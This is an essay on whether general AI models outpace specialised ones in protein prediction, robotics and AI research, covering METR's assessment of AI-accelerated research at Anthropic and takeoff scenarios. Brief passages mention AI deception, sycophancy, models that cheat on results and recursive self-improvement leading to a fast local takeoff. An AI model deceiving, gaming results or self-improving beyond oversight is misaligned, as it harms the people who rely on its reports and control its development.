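Most experiments on transfer use skills that people practise in writing, such as mathematics and programming, and foundation models are trained on millions of examples of both. Proteins and robots are harder tests because the important data come from laboratory measurements or physical contact. A biology textbook doesn't list the positions of the thousands of atoms in a particular protein, and a cookbook doesn't specify how hard to squeeze an egg when cracking it. If general models get ahead of narrow ones in these fields too, either models can learn more about the physical world from text and code than one would expect, or their developers have collected physical data.

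### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the order of the amino acids is cheap, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order.

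AlphaFold 2, which became famous in 2020, takes in a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. It searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. Suppose that whenever the amino acid at position 12 is unusually large, the one at position 80 is unusually small. The two positions are probably touching, because a protein with only one of these changes would fit together badly, and natural selection would tend to remove it.

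A neural network uses clues like this to fill in a table with an entry for every pair of positions. The entries have to describe an object that can exist in three dimensions, so the distances *d* between any three positions *i*, *j* and *k* must satisfy:

$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

If position 12 in a protein is 6 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from position 40, and position 40 is 5 ångströms from position 80, then positions 12 and 80 can't be more than 11 ångströms apart. AlphaFold's network revises its entry for each pair of positions by comparing it with the entries that link both positions to a third. This makes consistent distances easier to learn, although no fixed rule enforces them.

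The last part of the network places the amino acids in space and adjusts their positions and angles. The whole network then runs several more times, each time starting from its previous output. AlphaFold returns coordinates for the protein's atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. A low score often marks a stretch with no fixed shape.

AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. The system had learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been adding to since 1971. DeepMind needed those decades of experiments as well as a very good design.

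AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins attach to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website. By the end of the year, other groups had released similar models that anyone could download, so DeepMind's lead was as brief as its lead in Go.

Protein design starts with the shape instead. One specialised program generates a shape that should grip a target, such as part of a virus, and another proposes amino acids that should fold into it. AlphaFold can then check whether they would. The designer still has to make the protein in a laboratory to find out whether it works.

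### General models and biological data

A general language model can read a protein's sequence and still be poor at predicting the protein's properties. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports scores on 21 prediction tasks for DNA, RNA and proteins, such as estimating how stable a protein is. GPT-5.2 averaged 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0, while Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on data for these tasks, averaged 39.2. Newer general models may do better, but these two were already excellent at mathematics and programming, and that didn't make up for the missing biological data.

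Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, averaged 52.5. Its developers trained it on general subjects and more than 100 scientific tasks, and its biological training data contained the same information as Biology-Instruction's.

| Task | Biology-Instruction | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
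| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| RNA–protein interaction | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| RNA family | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

The laboratory concludes that a large generalist can beat a specialist at the specialist's own tasks. Intern-S1-Pro won 17 of the 21 tasks, but fluorescence and enzyme function account for almost half of the difference in averages. Without them, its lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8. The specialised model scored 2.57 on fluorescence, which suggests that it barely learned that task, so the gap there may reflect a problem with its training.

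The comparison can't show how much breadth helped, because Intern-S1-Pro is also the larger model and its developers reworded the biological data into more fluent text. The paper doesn't report training a large model on the reworded biological data alone, which would show whether the general training added anything to these scores. It is also debatable whether Intern-S1-Pro is a generalist, since Han and colleagues grouped it with the science-specialised models.

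Some scientific data don't suit text. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for signals such as brain waves and heartbeats. This component cuts each signal into short pieces and converts them into a form the language model can use. Intern-S1-Pro beat four general models on all nine signal tasks its developers reported, often by a wide margin. The general models were fairly small or old, but the result suggests that a general model may need new parts as well as new data.

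General models are more useful in biology when they can run specialised programs, just as they play better chess when they can run Stockfish. In 2024 researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub had a team of GPT-4o agents design nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose AlphaFold and two other programs and wrote code to connect them. People made and tested the 92 designs in a laboratory, and two bound better to recent variants. GPT-4o did much of the planning, but the predictions about proteins came from the specialised programs.

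General models have also helped to produce specialised ones. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4b micro by further training a small version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. That year, Google researchers also had Gemini repeatedly write, test and revise programs for combining single-cell measurements from different laboratories. Forty of the resulting methods beat the best human-made ones on a public leaderboard. This worked because the measurements already existed and a computer could score each program.

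In biology, general models make specialised ones easier to build and use, and both depend on experiments. The field therefore doesn't show general AI leaping ahead while specialised AI stops improving. A company that wanted a private lead in protein design would probably gain more from unpublished laboratory data than from a better chatbot.

### Models trained to move robots

Robotics has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Language models have trillions of words available to them, but robots have no similar supply of data, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Developers have to produce much of the training data themselves. Usually a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learns to imitate the recordings, as described in an interview in Scientific American's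 *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

Most dedicated robot models still begin with a general one. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google made RT-2 in 2023 by taking a language model that could understand images and training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting vision-language-action model takes in a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the banana", and returns numbers for the gripper's next position and rotation. The largest version produced only one to three commands a second, too slow for many tasks.

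Later models produce a whole series of movements at once. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with random numbers in place of its next 50 movements and improves them in ten steps:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{10}\, v(A_k, o)$$

Here *A* is the list of movements, *o* is the instruction together with what the robot sees and senses, and *v* is the network's estimate of how to change the list. After ten steps the random numbers have become a smooth motion, which the robot carries out while the model prepares the next one. Other systems split the work between a slow model and a fast one. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes Helix, in which the slow model interprets the scene and the fast one controls the robot 200 times a second.

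Dedicated models can be very reliable at tasks they have practised. In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, with a 99% success rate at jobs such as folding boxes. Physical Intelligence's robots have inserted keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras and no force sensors. The interviewee in Scientific American had expected these tasks to need force sensors, but more demonstrations were enough.

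Dedicated robot-control models do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) attributes this to their training data, which cover a limited range of tasks and surroundings. A model trained on hundreds of cardboard boxes may fold a new one perfectly but be unable to load a dishwasher.

### A general model at the controls

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, a general model can control a robot by setting the force of each motor directly, writing a control program, training a new controller, or instructing a dedicated robot model. Until recently, general models needed a lot of help with all but the last of these. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a system from before GPT-6 that had models write nine candidate programs at a time and saved useful functions from successful attempts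 for later tasks.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, needed much less help. Within days, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The model checked its progress through a camera and improved over several attempts. OpenAI had promoted the model's ability to use computers and make 3D models, and Williams suggests that people tried it on robots because its spatial reasoning had improved.

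*VICTR* (2026) describes how Astra controls a pair of robot arms. Astra first writes a program that connects to the robot, sends it a target position 30 times a second and stops it if something goes wrong. Astra then looks at images from three cameras, decides on a movement lasting one to three seconds and passes it to the program. After each movement, Astra looks again. Ordinary software works out how each joint should turn.

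This division of labour matters because Astra did worse when it had to choose the joint angles itself, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). "Move the gripper two centimetres left" is close to how people describe movement, while the matching joint angles mean little without a calculation. Astra is also too slow to react to everything that happens. It kept a four-legged robot walking for only five seconds when it had to send commands 50 times a second, according to the Chinese technology report *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026).

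In the same report, Astra attempted two tasks with a robot arm, 20 times each. It put a red block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. Dropping a block into a bowl allows an error of a few centimetres, but fitting a puzzle piece requires more precision, and a person would do the last part by feel.

### Language models against dedicated robot models

Astra was briefly first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of dedicated models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers 12 benchmarks for robots including arms, humanoids and wheeled robots, and reports that Astra beat existing methods by wide margins.

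Tests on the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum gave a more mixed result. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and Astra 75.99%. General models beat dedicated ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four general models tested did worse than the dedicated model Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both arms, so the knowledge it lacked was easy to put into words, unlike in the puzzle-piece case.

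In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested language models on physical robot arms. Its November follow-up, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks included watering plants, playing a melody on a toy piano and moving a chess piece to give checkmate. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

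| Model | Score out of 100 | Complete successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano, at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher and no laundry in the washing machine. Cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it, so a plan made from the last image quickly goes out of date. Artificial Analysis tested only language models, so we can't tell from the scores whether a dedicated model would have done better.

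The most direct comparison is the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes its ratings, which work like those in chess. If two systems have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the odds that the first gets a better score than the second on the same benchmark are:

$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_1 - R_2)/400}$$

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, has a rating of 2,051. π0, the best system in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250, so the odds are roughly 100 to 1 in Astra's favour. Claude Fable 5.2, released a few days earlier, has odds of about 50 to 1 against π0. The leading systems before these two had odds of about 20 to 1. For two years the leader's odds against π0 had doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Dedicated models have kept improving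 at the older pace, and general models now hold the top two places.

A model can be very likely to beat an old one and still not be ready to run a robot at work. On the hardest tasks in a version of RoboDojo that uses real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model use. Most of that goes to failed attempts, since a single attempt takes about a tenth as much. If the recent pace of improvement lasts another year, Playground expects nine successes in ten, each taking about three minutes and $12. That forecast is based on less than three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the improvement.

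GEN-1's 99% and the language model's 10% come from very different tests. Generalist chose jobs it had prepared its model for, while RoboDojo's hardest tasks were designed to be too hard for most systems. A factory that folds the same box all day needs a robot that does well on the first kind of test, while a household robot would need to do well on something closer to the second.

### Transfer, or training on robots?

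These gains may come from general ability. Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their results on 13 programming benchmarks. Models that programmed better usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that the two orders were identical). One would expect this if robot control came mainly from transfer, because these models control robots by writing code.

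The newest models don't fit the pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores predict, which multiplies its odds of winning by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher than predicted. Scores on a broad test of intelligence don't explain these gaps either. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at programming than Gemini 4 Argon but gained only 70 points at robot control. Playground suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun training their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this.

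OpenAI's reorganisation fits that explanation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that in November the company moved its robotics researchers into the divisions that build its general models. If Playground is right, transfer may explain much of the first Astra's skill, while the November jump came largely from specialist training inside a general model. That would resemble what happened in mathematics in 2025.

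### The dispute among robot makers

*Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports how the robot industry reacted to Astra. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said his greatest mistake had been not believing in AI enough. Without any extra training, Astra had controlled a Unitree robot as it changed paints and washed brushes. Wang thought GPT-7 might solve robot intelligence outright in 2027. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, said that putting Astra into his lab's existing robot software raised scores on all the lab's benchmarks to about 99% overnight.

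Others expect dedicated models to remain in use. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't "just take over everything", because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run inside a robot, which would need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. *VICTR* reaches a similar conclusion from its trial, in which Astra planned well but dedicated models carried out the movements better. Demonstrations also helped Astra less than they helped π0.5.

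Commercial interests probably explain part of this disagreement. Unitree is best known for robot bodies, which become more valuable if customers can rent a good controller from OpenAI. Physical Intelligence and Skild sell controllers, so Astra competes with their main product. One person in the industry told 徐 that many founders of robot companies were panicking, and investors had valued those companies on the assumption that general models couldn't easily enter the field.

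The objection about speed seems stronger than the one about skill. The puzzle piece and the laundry are hard for today's general models, but Playground found that the leader's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year with no measurable progress. A model that has to send images to a data centre and wait for an answer can't catch a falling glass, however well it interprets the scene. Developers could avoid that delay by distilling a large model into a small one that runs on the robot, as *VICTR* proposes, but the small model would be a specialised system.

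Of these fields, robotics comes closest to a general leap without matching specialised gains. In the autumn of 2026, general models began improving much faster, while dedicated models kept improving at their earlier pace. No company has gained a clear lead, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic both passed every dedicated system within eight days. Makers of dedicated models can use the new general ones. Williams expects them to have Astra build simulated rooms and generate training data, which would supply practice material they now have to record by hand. Simulated practice helps least where the simulation is least accurate, as with cloth, liquids and friction, so those tasks will still require robots to practise on real objects.

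## AI research: the specialised skill that could drive self-improvement

AI research involves little physical work. Its experiments run on computers and mostly produce numbers, so an AI could become excellent at it while still unable to load a dishwasher. A system that was good mainly at AI research could therefore come first, and its research could then produce a general system. This reverses the usual question of whether a general system would leave specialised ones behind.

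A lead in AI research would matter far more than a lead in chess, because AI research produces better AI. Sarma and colleagues say the indicator "most relevant to rapid capability gains" is AI speeding up AI research. AI companies are openly trying to achieve this. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

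A fairly narrow system could do AI research if the research takes only a few skills that a model can practise. If it takes broad knowledge and good judgement, AI would probably have to be good at a lot of other work before it could run a laboratory.

### The parts of AI research

A typical project involves writing code, running experiments, choosing which questions to study and judging the results.

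AI has advanced furthest in coding, partly because a computer can check whether a program works. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to company figures reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share may depend on what counts as a contribution, since earlier headlines put it at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and over 90% (The Decoder).

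Anthropic's research has not become 45 times faster. The Next Web reports that people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If coding once took half of an engineer's time, and each program also needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the engineer's output. Output has risen much more than that, so either AI is speeding up the other work too, or engineers are producing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers have become, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In one example from the discussion of Kwa's post, a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

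Running an experiment means starting a training run, watching for faults and fixing them. Much of this is programming with long waits, and some of it is easy to score. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it used a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because writing the code for each one could take two days. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. But even when a model writes the code in a minute, it still has to wait for the chips to finish the run.

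Choosing a research question seems to need more general ability. A researcher has to guess which experiment will matter, often long before anyone can check, and almost any knowledge might be relevant. But a model can learn some of this as a narrow skill. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, and let it search earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77% of pairs, while the general model o3 did no better than guessing. On ideas about language processing, the fine-tuned model was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

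That test uses a benchmark somebody has already chosen, so it doesn't address whether the benchmark is worth improving. Still, an AI company could train a similar model on its own records of experiments, including unpublished failures. Like Bridgewater's labels, those records would give the company a specialised advantage that rivals couldn't copy from public text.

Judging results may be the hardest part of AI research to reduce to a narrow skill. A surprising score could come from a real discovery, a bug, luck or a model that found a way to cheat, and telling these apart takes knowledge of whatever produced the score. The coding agents that wrote chess engines judged results poorly, overestimating their engines after too few test games. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 also included an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning, which are closer to this kind of judgement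 than a speed contest is.

### Measurable failures and research taste

Two studies from August 2026 show how much it matters whether somebody has already defined the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

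This is real research, but it was a favourable case for AI. People had already noticed the ten failures and found ways to measure them, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try something else. The models were small, so each attempt needed little compute. An agent with mediocre ideas can do well under these conditions if it tests enough of them.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could recognise a good idea in advance. Each model saw pairs of proposals for safety research and had to choose the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

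The test has only 92 pairs. Someone flipping a coin would match the experts on at least 55 of them about 4% of the time, so even the best model's 60% is weak evidence of any skill. The labels are also the experts' opinions, and some of the proposals they rejected might have worked. But newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

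Weak judgement is a much bigger problem when a trial needs thousands of chips for weeks than when it costs a few dollars, because a company can afford only a few trials that large. AI may therefore greatly speed up the cheap, measurable parts of AI research while people still decide which of the most expensive experiments to run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.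 The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not test those models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

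| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from choices such as how to model task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

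In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased internal models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. An outsider who watches only product launches could therefore miss an acceleration while it is happening.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI had a large influence in late 2025. AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic's staff disagree about that share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

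In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and the company counted a missing answer as a "no". The 12-fold figure is consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, because faster researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times faster to double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier estimated about five times.

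Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures of model training, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis behind that conclusion.

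Anthropic said it withheld the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, and if so, it suggests that some of the methods are still secret and worth copying. But the public has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it, and METR was far from certain, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the wider problem that almost all evidence about automated AI research depends on what companies choose to release.

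Better benchmarks would help, but they are becoming harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks, so those benchmarks can show little further progress.

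### The research that Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The paper proposes that AI developers publish three measurements: how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

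IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while people only supervise.

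Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between people and AI. This helps explain how the share that Claude led could rise so quickly. If Claude is almost able to lead many of the tasks it collaborates on, a modest improvement in the model can enable it to lead a large number of them.

One weakness of the rating method is that Claude models judged how much of the work Claude had done. Human reviewers could check this by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Tasks also differ greatly in importance. Claude could lead a quarter of the work by preparing data and fixing broken runs, while people made all the decisions that determined whether the next model was any good. Something like this would be consistent with METR's report that AI still can't do major work on the most important parts of model training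 without human help, though Anthropic's researchers had seen early "signs of life".

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach it. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

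In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

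On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

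A company that waits for benchmark results will always be late, because the research behind those results has already happened. Relying on expectations avoids that delay but makes the claim much harder to check. Anthropic has not named the future models it has in mind or published how much acceleration it expects from them. It also has a reason not to declare the threshold too early, since doing so brings plans for expensive security and monitoring, but rapid progress attracts investors. The November statement shows what Anthropic's leaders expect, and adds little to METR's evidence about what has happened so far.

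### General models or dedicated research systems

Anthropic's gains came mainly from Claude models, which are general. The best-known dedicated system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system improves computer programs. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores each version. AlphaEvolve then gives some of the best versions so far to a Gemini model, which suggests changes. AlphaEvolve tests the new versions, saves the promising ones and repeats the process.

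AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. It also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, speeding up Gemini's training was a small case of recursive self-improvement. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each round of this self-improvement took months.

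AlphaEvolve's search procedure is specialised, because it works only where a computer can score the result, but the ideas come from a general model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, could change only a single short function and got no benefit from larger language models. AlphaEvolve can change whole files, and its results were worse when the team used only a small model, and also when it removed the step that builds on earlier versions. The general model and the specialised procedure both contributed, as in Google's other systems for mathematics.

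AlphaEvolve also did better than AlphaTensor, a narrower DeepMind system that used a method like AlphaZero's to find faster ways of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Here again, a general model in a specialised role beat a network trained for one task.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares general models on self-improvement and ten other fields, including law, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, at only 12%. GPT-6 Astra won "convincingly" on self-improvement, and Gemini 4 Carbon was narrowly the best at software engineering. Skill at AI research therefore seems partly separate from both general ability and ordinary programming.

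Almost every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. This doesn't show that AI has become good at improving AI before becoming good at law, because GDPx is better for comparing models within a field than for comparing fields. Kan and colleagues chose tasks that the leading models usually fail, and a legal task may be harder or easier for a lawyer than a self-improvement task is for an AI researcher. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

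There is no public evidence of a system that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else. General models have become unusually good at the parts of research that a computer can check. Excellence at AI research could still come first within a general model, if its research skills improved much faster than its other abilities. Outsiders would find this hard to notice if the company used the model only for its own research.

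### Whether the gains reach other work

How far a research gain spreads depends on what it improves. If AI finds a way to train models with 10% less computing power, the company can use the saving to improve its model at law, chemistry and everything else in the training data. If AI builds a better set of practice problems for database programming, the gain may hardly extend beyond databases. AlphaEvolve's faster calculation was a general gain, although a small one.

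Anthropic's index combines many benchmarks, so the acceleration at Anthropic was not limited to AI research. But the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how well the result applies to less well-defined work. In the TASTE results, two of the newer models scored near chance at choosing between research proposals, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse, even though it was excellent at controlling robots. Rapid progress on measurable tasks had not carried over to a skill that AI would need to direct its own research.

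AI improved quickly at robotics, mathematics and programming in the autumn of 2026, as one would expect if faster AI research were already benefiting many fields. But developers were also spending more money and collecting more data in those fields, and nobody has published an analysis that separates these causes. A useful test would be to remove AI-discovered improvements from a training run one at a time and measure which of the model's abilities get worse. Only the developers have the records and computing power to do this.

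The gains have not clearly put one company ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on the self-improvement tasks in GDPx, but the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR has not published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic may look unusual mainly because it let outsiders see its data.

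## What each answer implies for takeoff speed

If one company's AI became excellent at AI research and the company kept it private, a fast local takeoff could follow. But the consequences depend on whether general AI leaps ahead alone, general and specialised AI advance together, or specialised systems lead.

| What improves first | Speed of takeoff | Local or global |
|---|---|---|
| General AI alone | Fast | Local, unless several developers make the leap at about the same time |
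| General and specialised AI together | Fast or slow | Global |
| Specialised systems | Slow, at least at first | Global |
| AI research | Fast if the gains feed on themselves, otherwise slow | Local if the leader keeps its gains private |

### Four orders of progress

If only general AI leaps, the result is closest to Yudkowsky's foom. One system goes from mediocre to far better than people at most tasks, while banks, hospitals and rival laboratories still have the tools they had a month earlier. Takeoff is local if only one developer can make the leap. In robotics, two companies made a leap at almost the same time, so neither got far ahead of the other.

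General and specialised AI improve together when a developer sells access to each new foundation model and other firms quickly turn it into medical, legal and engineering products. The developer has better AI than before, but so do its customers and competitors. In that case, takeoff is global, and its speed depends mainly on how quickly the foundation models improve.

If specialised systems lead, separate programs become excellent at fields such as law, chip design and computer security before any single system can do all of them. Progress is probably slow at first, because each field needs its own data and products. By the time a general system arrives, people will already have very good specialised tools. The pace could pick up later if some specialised systems are good at building AI.

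AI research could also come first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw no sign of recursive self-improvement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that models such as GPT-6 can't automate all office work, because they lack some basic learning abilities. But the reader's experience is weak evidence against Patel's forecast, because if AI research is automated first, people in most workplaces will notice little until late in the takeoff.

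Astral Codex Ten describes a fast takeoff as one in which whoever has the first powerful AI controls what happens, which fits a lone leap by general AI. It describes a slow takeoff as a process that many companies and governments influence, which fits a gradual advance led by specialised systems. But if both kinds of AI advanced quickly together, there would be little time to prepare and nobody would be in control.

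### What matching gains rule out

If specialised systems keep up with general AI, that is a good reason to doubt a local takeoff. Takeoff could still be fast, though, because both kinds of AI could double in capability every month.

How closely everyone else needs to follow the leader depends on the speed. Suppose everyone's AI improves at the same rate, but other people's tools are always a fixed time behind the leader's. The leader's advantage is:

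$$\text{lead} = 2^{d/T}$$

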